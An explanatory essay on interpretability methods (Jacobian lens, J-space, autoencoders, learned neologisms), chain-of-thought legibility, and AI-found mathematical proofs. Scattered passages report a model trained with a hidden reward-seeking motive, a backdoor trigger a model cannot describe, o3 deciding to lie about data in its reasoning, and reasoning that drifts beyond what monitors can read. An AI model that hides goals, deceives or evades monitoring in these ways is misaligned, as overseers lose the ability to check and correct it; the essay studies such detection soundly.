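J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Each entry in *J* measures how much one number in the final activation changes when one number in the middle activation changes very slightly. The average covers a thousand passages, and includes effects on later tokens as well as the current one. It therefore keeps what tends to make the model say a word in many contexts and loses what matters only in one. The list of words comes from

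lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where *norm* rescales the numbers and *softmax* turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

In a small example, the activation is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has two words, "ant" with the row (1, 0) and "spider" with the row (0, 1). The logit lens scores "ant" at 2 and "spider" at 1. If the later layers swap the two numbers, *J* turns (2, 1) into (1, 2). Without the rescaling, the Jacobian lens then scores "ant" at 1 and "spider" at 2, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 27 and 73 per cent.

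*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article with a small reproduction, compares the logit lens with the Jacobian lens on an open Google model with 34 layers. For a sentence about the animal that spins webs, the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" from layer 21.

The words can also correspond to steps in a model's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens, though neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected new answer for 70 per cent of 50 such questions.

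They also applied the lens to the model with the hidden motive. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even at the start of the model's answers to ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never did in a comparison model. This supports the autoencoder's result, because the lens can't invent a story the way the autoencoder can. But a list of words doesn't show how the words are related. On six transcripts from the autoencoder study, an agent with the lens did about as well as one with an autoencoder on four, and worse on two. In one of those two, the agent had to work out that the model knew it had achieved a hidden goal, and the lens showed only hints such as "reward". The comparison is biased towards the autoencoder, since the correct answers came from the autoencoder study.

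### The small part of an activation that words account for

Every token in the vocabulary has its own direction under the Jacobian lens, and together these directions can reproduce almost any activation if one uses enough of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. They define the J-space as the set of activations that one can write as

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ

where each *v* is the direction for a token, each *c* is zero or positive, and *k* is usually no more than 25. For any activation, the closest point in this set is its J-space part, and the rest is what the words leave out.

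The J-space part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. Even so, it has a large effect on what the model says and works out. To try to change which item the model said it was thinking of, the researchers took directions for whole concepts, which had 6 to 7 per cent of their variance in the J-space, and split each into its J-space part and the rest. Exchanging the J-space parts moved the new item into the model's top five answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for exchanging the much larger remainders.

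*J-Space* points out that a number's share of the variance can differ from its share of the information. Suppose one number in an activation is always 10 or −10, and another is a whole number from 1 to 8, with every value equally likely. The first has a variance of 100 and the second has a variance of 5.25, or 5 per cent of the total. But the first has two possible values and so carries one bit of information, while the second has eight and carries three bits, which is three quarters of the total.

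This matters for natural language autoencoders too. If a concept accounts for 1 per cent of the variance and the verbalizer leaves it out, a score of 0.80 falls only to 0.79. That drop would be easy to miss, even if the model's answer depended on the concept.

To see what the J-space is for, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed it by removing the ten most active word directions at each token, across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still write fluently, classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. At the highest setting, its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about spiders, dropped to almost zero. It did much worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. Its performance on school-level mathematics fell much less when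 it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

These results are some of the better evidence that language models reason with concepts that people have words for. If flexible reasoning has to pass through directions linked to words, a concept without a word would be hard for the model to reason with flexibly. But the researchers had to know which directions to exchange, so they chose questions whose intermediate steps they knew, such as a country or an animal. Suppressing the J-space shows that the model needs it, but the model may need other directions as well. An unfamiliar concept could also appear in the J-space as a mixture of words that seem unrelated to a reader.

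### Concepts longer than one token

A more basic limit is that the lens has directions only for single tokens, and many ordinary words are longer than one token. When Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed "black", and for photosynthesis it showed "phot", so a reader had to guess the rest of the word.

Gurnee and colleagues tried two ways around this. For one of these, the template lens, they listed about 12,700 common words and asked Claude to write passages that each stop just before one of the words would naturally appear. They then averaged the activations at the end of each word's passages and corrected for what all the words have in common, which gave a direction for that word. The template lens identified "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, and it worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens.

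The oracle lens needs no list, because it uses one model trained to propose short phrases for an activation and another trained to turn phrases into directions. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, one of its phrases was "this dosage be toxic". On held-out conversations with Haiku 4.5, its phrases accounted for an average of 31 per cent of the variance. This figure is hard to compare with the others because it was calculated after a rescaling.

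Both extensions help with concepts whose names take several tokens or that fit in a short phrase. Neither can name a concept that the language has no expression for, although researchers could add a direction for an invented word once they had found the concept. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes get lists they can't make sense of, even in the layers where the lens usually works. They don't know whether these come from noise in the averaging, concepts with no single-token name, or real content that they fail to recognise.

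### What a system can do but not describe

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare the J-space with the human brain. They helped develop the theory that inspired the research, and they discussed their commentary with Anthropic's team while writing it. According to their theory, most of the brain's work, such as recognising faces or keeping the body upright, happens automatically and without awareness, and only a little information becomes available to talk about and reason with.

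This comparison suggests that a lot of untranslated content could be useful and ordinary. Most people can recognise a friend's face but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out of a crowd. They have a concept of the face but lack access to how they recognise it.

In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, a language model had to track how many characters a line contained to break lines in the right place. While it was continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing the directions for numbers didn't affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long the line was, "46" appeared in the lens, and the same change made the model answer "65". The model had already represented the line's length, and the question brought that information into the J-space. So some of what lies outside the J-space at any moment is familiar content that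 the model could express if asked.

Asking a model about its internal states may produce a false explanation. Dehaene and Naccache note that people often invent explanations for what they do, and that a language model's account of how it adds two numbers has little to do with how it adds them. A verbalizer starts as a copy of the subject model, so it could have the same weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that may be unable to describe a hidden trigger for its bad behaviour, even when other methods can detect the trigger. If a concept without a word worked the same way, the model might use it reliably but describe it as something else.

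### What the untranslated remainder could be

Natural language autoencoders leave 20 to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the J-space leaves more than 90 per cent. The unexplained variance could be noise, bookkeeping, familiar content that the method describes badly, or concepts that people have no words for.

Noise here means variation in activations that has no consistent effect on what the model does. It doesn't mean random variation between runs, because a network gives the same activation every time it processes the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. Some of what an autoencoder fails to reconstruct is probably noise. Part of the error may also come from the reconstructor, which has to guess thousands of exact numbers from a few hundred words and could get them wrong even if the description were complete.

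Gurnee and colleagues sorted the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely they matched a few word directions. At most about 15 per cent matched closely, excluding features that mainly trigger the next word. The features that matched least were mostly about syntax and formatting, which is direct evidence that some of the model's internal states do bookkeeping. One responded to the variable in a loop that counts down, and another to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. But these descriptions came from the usual labelling procedure, which gives every feature the nearest human phrase. A feature labelled "first digit of a page range" might also depend on something nobody has thought to test.

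Much of what has no single-word translation seems to be familiar content that longer text can recover, and some of it is just the identity of the last word. A description of a few hundred tokens can recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance, far more than 25 single words can. This comparison is rough, because the figures come from different models and the autoencoder's words may not have their usual meaning.

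No result so far shows that any of the remainder consists of concepts without words, but these methods would have trouble showing it. The remainder's size and the failure to describe it could both have other explanations. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to find out what the remainder does.

### An experiment that could separate the possibilities

They could start by exchanging remainders between texts. Let *ĥ* be the reconstruction of an activation from its description, and *r* the part left over, so that for text A

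h(A) = ĥ(A) + r(A)

An experimenter can then run the model on text A with the activation ĥ(A) + r(B), where r(B) is the remainder from text B. If this doesn't change the answers, even on hard problems that take all the model's ability, the remainder is noise for those tasks.

If the answers change, the researchers could repeat the exchange with pairs of texts that match in all routine features, such as the last word, its grammatical role, its position and the length of the line. If those features caused the change, the exchange should no longer affect the answers. If it still does, the researchers could show both texts to several AI explainers and have them write new, much longer descriptions. A new reconstructor, trained on separate texts whose descriptions people had checked, would then try to recover the remainder from the new descriptions. Success would suggest that the remainder held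 familiar content that the original verbalizer had described badly.

| What the remainder contains | Exchange between any two texts | Exchange between texts with matching routine properties | Longer, checked descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | No effect | No effect | Recover nothing useful |
| Bookkeeping | Changes answers | No effect | Recover it if they list the routine properties |
| Familiar content, badly described | Changes answers | Changes answers | Recover it |
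| A concept without words | Changes answers | Changes answers | Fail to recover it |

Real remainders would contain a mixture, so the researchers would have to remove what each step explained before starting the next. Exchanging remainders can also create an activation unlike any the model normally produces, and that alone might change the answers. The researchers could check for this by exchanging remainders between texts that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as a person's name.

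Anything left at the end would be only a candidate, since the explainers may have missed a familiar description. The researchers could then show people pairs of texts, one where the candidate pattern is strong and one where it is weak, and ask them to predict which is which in new pairs. A comparison group would study pairs chosen for an unrelated pattern, a control that the study with the grandmasters lacked. If people learned to predict the pattern and could then describe it in familiar terms, it was already familiar. If they could predict it but had no existing words for it, they would have learned a new concept. If they couldn't learn it, the concept might be beyond them, or the examples might have been poor.

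Researchers would be wise to try the whole procedure first on a concept they have planted in a model. They could train the model on a task with made-up symbols, whose solution depends on a distinction that no text in its training describes, and confirm that it had learned to use the distinction. Since they would know the rule, they could check every description against it. If the procedure classified the distinction as noise, or a verbalizer described it as a matter of style, then failing to find concepts people lack in a real model would be weak evidence that it has none.

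## New words for machine concepts, and model reasoning that people cannot read

A natural language autoencoder can only describe an activation in words that already exist. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in a position paper that existing words aren't enough. They treat interpretability as communication between people and machines with different concepts, and they want new words for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn. A useful new word would be general enough to reuse in many contexts but still have a precise meaning.

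In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim gives the example of the Korean word *jeong*, which means a feeling between liking and loving that is never romantic and takes time to grow. Kim thinks an outsider would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand it fully. But the outsider could learn it through explanations in English. After that, the new word is useful because nobody has to repeat the explanation.

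The position paper demonstrates the idea with one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that controls their variety. People already have both concepts, so the demonstration shows that models can learn new words, but not that people need the words.

### Training one new word

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) adds a new token and trains only its embedding. The rest of the model stays frozen, so the model behaves as before unless the prompt contains the new word.

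The researchers use Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. The new word's embedding starts as a copy of an unrelated word's, such as "accurate" or "single". The researchers take a question such as "How do I get promoted?" and add "Give me a ~new answer", where "~new" stands for the new word. They pair this prompt with an answer that shows the concept and with the model's usual answer, which doesn't. Training then adjusts the embedding to make the first answer more likely relative to the second, without giving the model a definition of the word.

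The researchers trained words for seven simple concepts, using 700 questions for each and testing on 100 others. They scored each word by

gap closed = (result with the word − usual result) / (result in the training answers − usual result)

For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the answers used to train the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. The new word brought Gemma's average down to about 2 sentences, closing 98 per cent of the gap.

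They then asked Gemma for synonyms of each word and asked it twelve open questions about the word's meaning. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarised the answers to these questions as an instruction. To check a synonym or an instruction, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the gap it closed. They call this plug-in evaluation.

| What the training answers had in common | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
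|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Incorrect | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did surprisingly well, considering that Gemma had been given only examples. But a description can score well without being accurate. The one for incorrect answers included instructions to write random strings of characters and misspell words. It closed 127 per cent of the gap because it made the answers even more incorrect than the training examples.

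It is also unclear how much of each description came from Gemma's own account of the word, because Gemini could use the style of Gemma's replies as well as their content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this affected the description for "like", since Gemma may have used the word often in its answers. Describing a model from its writing style is useful, but it doesn't show that the model can explain its own concepts.

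### What is a "lack answer"?

In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word that stood for single-sentence answers. The researchers thought this was a mistake until they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions and Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, 65 per cent of the way to a single sentence. With the same instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash's median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Gemma's recipe for tiramisu became little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The researchers call words like this machine-only synonyms, because they work on models but make no sense to people.

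"Lack" is probably a strange name for a familiar concept. The researchers chose the training answers, and people already know what a one-sentence answer is. But the model may have learned something slightly different from what the researchers intended. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a plain request for a single-sentence answer didn't produce the terse tone that "lack" and the new word did. "Curt" or "bare" might therefore be a better translation, and people have those concepts too.

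Some of Gemma's other odd synonyms may come from the existing word whose embedding the researchers copied to create each new word. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The word for answers full of "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

Asking for an "accurate" answer also closed 27 per cent of the gap for short answers, although accuracy has little to do with length. A fairer test of "lack" would compare it with random words in the same sentence. The Gemini result suggests the effect isn't limited to Gemma, but Google made both models, so they may have learned the association from similar data.

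Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability, for their length, than to a reference answer. This is closer to a machine concept, because people can't judge it just by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when prompted with the new word, and 28 per cent when given five examples instead. But a word for short answers, trained alongside it, produced these high-probability answers 72 per cent of the time, so much of the concept may just be brevity. Brevity can't explain all of it, because the new word still helped when the researchers also asked for numbers, and very few of those answers were short.

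### Later experiments with learned words

A new word may offer little advantage over an ordinary instruction when people can already describe the concept. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained a word for short answers in the open model Mistral 7B. The word closed 95.5 per cent of the gap, and an English instruction closed 94.8 per cent. For answers suitable for young schoolchildren, the new word closed 69 per cent and the instruction 86 per cent.

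When Park and colleagues asked the model about the new word for child-friendly answers, it sometimes invented other words, such as "Poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. They suspect these were failed attempts to produce the new word, which the model had never learned to write. So an invented word is weak evidence of a new concept.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained new words that a model could write as well as read. The training included naming a behaviour, recognising it, and deciding which of two answers showed more of it. One word stood for reckless advice about extreme sports. They then trained models on reckless advice with this word as the whole system prompt, so that the models would associate the behaviour with the word, and removed the word before deployment.

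When Africa and Holmes used an English label for this instead, anyone could bring the behaviour back by typing the label, which made one model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions 32 per cent of the time. When the label in training was the new word, typing the English version had almost no effect (0.1 per cent). Africa and Holmes tried 21 kinds of typed prompt, including descriptions of the behaviour and lookalikes of the new word. For reckless advice about sports and finance, none raised the danger score more than 0.02 above the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. An automated search for effective prompts, which needed access to the model's internals, worked better on two of the three models.

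Reckless advice is a familiar concept, yet none of the ordinary wordings tested had the same effect as the learned word. Plug-in evaluation could therefore fail even for a concept people already have. If researchers found a word in a model whose effect they couldn't reproduce in English, they would still need other evidence that its meaning was new.

### Teaching people through conversation

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* proposes that a model should teach people what its new words mean through conversation. The model would keep track of what a person knows and finds confusing, and offer explanations without waiting for the right question. In the paper's hypothetical example, a language-model version of AlphaZero names a new concept "super_chess_37", works out which parts of it a player almost understands, and sets puzzles to match. The study with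 the grandmasters used only examples, so the players couldn't ask what they had missed.

As in the test suggested earlier for the grandmasters, people would have to predict whether the concept is present in new cases. Suppose a player sees 40 new positions, half of which involve the concept, and classifies 34 correctly, which is 85 per cent compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The player could pass without being able to put the concept into words. Where nobody can calculate the right answers, the paper suggests measuring whether people improve at the task, for example whether a player's chess rating rises. This is weaker evidence, because a rating can rise for many other reasons.

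The approach depends on a cooperative model, and the paper recommends examining a model's internals directly when deception would be dangerous. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the explanation depends on the path each conversation takes, which makes experiments hard to repeat. Even a cooperative model can explain itself wrongly. Testing people on new cases helps reveal this, because a false explanation should often lead them to wrong predictions. To find out whether conversation helps, researchers would also need a comparison group that spent the same time studying examples.

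The proposal suggests using language models as stand-ins for human learners, because experiments with people are slow and expensive. This could help improve the teaching, but it wouldn't show that people can learn a superhuman concept, since the model standing in for them might already have the concept.

Later work has mostly taught new words to models rather than people. Singh and colleagues use "agentic" interpretability differently, to mean making statistical models readable to AI agents, and they leave tests with people for later. The grandmaster study still seems to be the closest thing to a test of the proposal.

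### Reasoning text that drifts away from English

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. A correct answer gets the same reward whether or not people can read the reasoning.

Some models' written reasoning is very strange. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* opens with a transcript, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 decides to lie about scientific data and writes of "synergy customizing illusions". Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reproduce reasoning from GPT-5 that includes the line "Ear illusions". They also describe DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese. Penalising the mixture made its reasoning easier to read but harmed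 its performance. Bilingual people also mix languages, so the mixing isn't a sign of new concepts.

Researchers disagree about how much unreadable reasoning to expect by default. The strangest examples come from OpenAI's models, and most other companies' models write reasoning that is much closer to ordinary English. But outsiders often can't tell whether developers trained those models to keep their reasoning readable.

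Sullivan and Koller offer a theoretical argument that the problem will be hard to avoid. They measure drift by comparing the probability that people would write a given chain of thought and answer with the probability that the model would:

drift = average over prompts of Σ P(text) × log₂ [P(text) / M(text)]

Here *P* is the probability for people and *M* is the probability for the model. They prove that rewarding correct answers puts no upper limit on drift, but training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does. They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. They suggest that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning to make models more capable.

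The second proof doesn't really support that conclusion, because this measure of drift includes the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and people who write certain reasoning then answer 12 nine times out of ten and 13 the rest of the time. A model that writes the same reasoning but answers 12 with a probability of 0.99 has a drift of about 0.2 bits. At 0.999999 the drift is 1.5 bits, and it keeps growing as the model becomes more certain, even though the reasoning stays the same.

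Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model wrote human-like reasoning on problems people usually get wrong, and still got the right answers, its words would have to mean something different from what people mean by them. But the model could also write a correct argument in plain English that people hadn't thought of. This would also count as drift, although people could read it.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating written solutions. Other models then saw part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer. For two of the three, reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from imitation, even between versions with similar accuracy. Those two had to learn new behaviour, while about two thirds of the third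 model's improvement came from learning to stop after giving its answer. This fits Sullivan and Koller's view that drift comes from learning new kinds of task, but three small models are not much evidence.

For the same two models, copies that went through separate runs of reinforcement learning also had more trouble following one another's reasoning. If this holds for larger models, an AI monitor may be unable to read another system's reasoning even when both had the same training.

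A stronger model's reasoning can also be hard to follow just because it leaves things out. An expert who skips obvious steps can confuse a beginner without using any concept that the beginner couldn't learn. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models growing portions of 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models and measured how often the weaker models reached the right answer. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model ranked eleventh of the 12 for how much its reasoning helped, but Kimi K2, one of the next most accurate, ranked first.

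### Does the odd wording mean anything to the model?

Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, which found that removing the illegible parts of a chain of thought considerably harmed performance. They conclude that the text is useful to the model and therefore legible to it. The text does seem useful, but text can be useful without having a meaning. Each extra token gives a model more computation before it answers, so even meaningless filler might help. Researchers could test this by replacing the illegible parts with unrelated text of the same length.

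*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to make a model's answer depend on its written reasoning. A strange phrase in that reasoning could therefore have no effect on the answer.

If replacing a passage with filler harms performance, researchers could next try replacing the passage with a plain English paraphrase. If performance recovers, the odd wording probably expressed something familiar. If it doesn't, the paraphrase may have missed the meaning, or the model may depend on the exact tokens.

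Much of the odd language in finished answers can be translated. People have nicknamed the style of Anthropic's coding agents "Claudish". Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Yuntian Deng, who built a translator for Claudish, says in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* that many Claudish terms come from existing technical fields, and admits to having started using some of them. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that leading models overuse constructions that are hard for people to process, such as rare word combinations and verbs made from nouns. These constructions make familiar ideas harder to read, but readers can get used to some of them.

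The stranger words in private reasoning, such as "illusions", may be different. Researchers could study such a word with the same kind of teaching experiment as an activation's untranslated remainder, and check whether replacing it changes the model's answers. If people learned to predict where the model uses "illusions", replacing it changed the answers, and no existing word or description worked in its place, it would be a good candidate for a new concept that people can learn.

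## AI discoveries in mathematics and biology that people had to learn afterwards

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems before any person did, and mathematicians have been trying to understand the solutions since. Their progress is some evidence about whether people can understand ideas that a machine found first. Many of the new proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so people can be sure that a result is right long before they understand it.

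Mathematics also differs from the other cases because every new object must be defined in terms of older ones, so a mathematician can always look up what a strange object is. The hard part is seeing why the object helps, or keeping enough of the argument in mind to follow it.

| Result | Release in 2026 | What came out first | An account for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture (false) | 20 July | Three formulas | Derivation from simpler ideas, one day later |
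| Unique Games Conjecture (true) | 6 October | A paper that experts found very hard to read, and Lean code | Clearer version written by Claude, within 12 days |
| Riemann hypothesis (true) | 20 November | 17 million lines of Lean | 265-page guide with gaps, two days later |
| Invariant subspace problem (the answer is no) | 2 December | Five-page paper and Lean code | The paper itself |

### Three formulas and a day of work

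The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian shows whether one can undo the map near a point. The conjecture held that if the Jacobian is the same nonzero number everywhere, a single polynomial map undoes the original everywhere.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three variables and credited the company's model Claude Fable with work that led to it (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*). The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand, but the check doesn't explain why such a map exists. Its Jacobian could have had about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and they all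 cancel, even though three polynomials the size of those in the map have only 360 coefficients to adjust in total.

The mathematician Terence Tao gave an explanation the next day in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. Other people had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it with simpler tools. It starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Take

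(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

The linear factor of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) could be any of the three brackets, with the other two multiplied together as the quadratic. Three different inputs therefore give the same cubic, so one can't undo the multiplication in general. But one can undo it locally. If the linear factor was x − 1 and the cubic's roots shift slightly to 1.01, 2 and 2.99, the linear factor must now be x − 1.01. Tao keeps the linear factor's root apart from the other two by fixing the resultant, a quantity that is zero when two polynomials share a root, at a nonzero value.

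The last step cuts this construction down to three dimensions. The result has to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and it is for one of the three possible kinds of cut. Tao can confirm this by calculation but has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

Factoring and resultants are old ideas, so the machine clearly combined familiar concepts in a way people had missed. People soon understood the discovery, though one step is still somewhat mysterious. It must have helped that it all fits in three formulas.

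### A short proof about infinitely many dimensions

In a finite-dimensional space, every linear transformation of complex vectors maps at least one line into itself. Such a line is an example of an invariant subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that these lines are a basic tool because they let mathematicians break a transformation into simpler pieces. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space, also has an invariant subspace besides zero and the whole space. Claude's paper constructs a bounded transformation whose only invariant subspaces are those two.

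Anthropic's researchers read this proof, confirmed it and improved its presentation before its release, so some people already understood it. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean version, ran it through three checkers, and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, a larger class of spaces that don't all have angles. The audit describes the new transformation as a stack of small shifting blocks. Shifts are among the most familiar examples in the field, which suggests that this proof also recombines familiar ideas, but outside specialists have had only a few days to study it.

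OpenAI's models had produced a weaker result of the same kind in October, and it shows how hard it can be to separate new ideas from old ones. In *What the Machine Invented* (2026), Xie rates the construction behind it as new, but its last step resembles a simple puzzle. Suppose people stand in a ring and each must hold a larger number than the neighbour on their right. This is impossible, because going all the way round would make the first person's number smaller than itself. The proof builds an infinite system in which a similar impossible descent would have to occur.

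### "Alien craziness" in the Unique Games proof

The Unique Games Conjecture is about networks in which every point is assigned one of several colours. Each link has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. According to the conjecture, it is extremely hard to tell networks where nearly all the rules can hold at once from networks where hardly any can. If so, for many practical problems it is also extremely hard to find better approximate solutions than standard methods already give.

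Proofs in this area usually encode each colour as a string of bits, so that a test can detect cheating by reading only a few bits. The long code, for example, records the answer to every yes-or-no question about the colour. With three colours, there are 2³ = 8 such questions. The test then checks whether the answers stay consistent under a little random noise.

OpenAI's proof uses a different code. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes text messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years. On the evening of the release, she described the code as "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and "some alien craziness". But many of her complaints were about the writing. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and she thought nobody could read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra for the main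 claims about the code, it gathered them from all over the paper.

Some of the difficulty was therefore bad exposition, which people can fix, but they also have to learn a new object. Xie also rates the code as new, but its design lets the proof apply an existing theorem unchanged. The noise hardly ever alters an honest answer. Moshkovitz still suspects there may be another proof using a more natural code, which would make the strange one useful but not essential.

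Three computer scientists already working on the subject rushed to publish a milestone of their own when rumours of the proof spread in September, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026). Still, the day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of OpenAI's new proofs. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch reports that his colleague Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Gasarch expects people to produce enlightening accounts of their own, but warns that this will take time.

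### How much was new?

Xie examined 38 of the 372 groups of results that OpenAI released in October, chosen because the problems were prominent. Several contained techniques that Xie rated as new. Others used an established theorem in an unexpected place, such as a 2009 theorem about computer circuits in a proof about the prime factors of whole numbers. None introduced a new theory on the scale of the largest frameworks of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries.

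These ratings are provisional because AI systems did the initial reading and searched the literature unevenly. If they missed an older source, a device would look newer than it is. They could also make a new device seem more familiar than it is by describing it in terms of the most similar known device, as the labelling loop does with features.

The Komlós conjecture is probably the best example of people catching up with a difficult AI proof. It states that, for some constant *C*, any number of vectors of length at most 1 can be divided into two groups whose sums differ by at most *C* in every coordinate. The first proof came from an AI system and used advanced techniques. Within thirty days, mathematicians, some of them using AI, had simplified that proof and found an elementary one. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (Hollom, 2026) explains the elementary proof at three levels of detail.

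Hollom's simpler proof is less precise. It gives *C* = 18√3, or about 31, while the first proof gives *C* = 3√(2π), or about 7.5. Hollom thinks it may also be harder to motivate, although it is easier to follow. Checking each step of a proof and seeing why someone would take it are different kinds of understanding, and people can gain one before the other.

Smaller cases look similar. For example, *Product Expansion of Random Codes via Analytic Techniques* (2026) includes a proof that ChatGPT supplied. The researchers found ChatGPT's version "not readily understandable" and had to restructure and rewrite it.

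### Seventeen million lines that nobody had read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a function that encodes the prime numbers can equal zero. Alpöge and Claude proved it, along with a more general version, but released only a four-page note and Lean code. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that experts couldn't make sense of the note's outline, and that one said the Lean code was the only reason to take the claim seriously. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates compares the proof to Move 37.

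A proof checker only confirms that each statement follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it can certify a result that no person understands. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that one independent checker went through 1,484,729 definitions and statements for the proof without finding an error. People still had to make sure that the five final theorems meant what everyone thought they meant, which takes human concepts but is a tiny part of the work.

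De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and learn from, so a machine-checked result that nobody understands doesn't qualify. Their objection is about what mathematicians should value and what "proof" should mean, and the Riemann hypothesis is true whether or not the result counts as a proof.

Most of the proof's length turned out to be unnecessary. Alpöge had said that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, after first giving a figure of more than 250,000 as a joke, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. They also made a longer edition, of about 300,000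 lines, that is easier for people to follow.

This is a reason to be careful about judging ideas by their length. Listing the neurons that one Gemma model uses on a single token takes nearly 3 million words, and that list might also have a much shorter equivalent, although nobody has found one.

Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with three AI systems, shows how far human understanding had got after two days. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory. It doesn't fully prove any of them. A reader can therefore see how the thirteen statements imply the hypothesis, but not yet why all of them are true.

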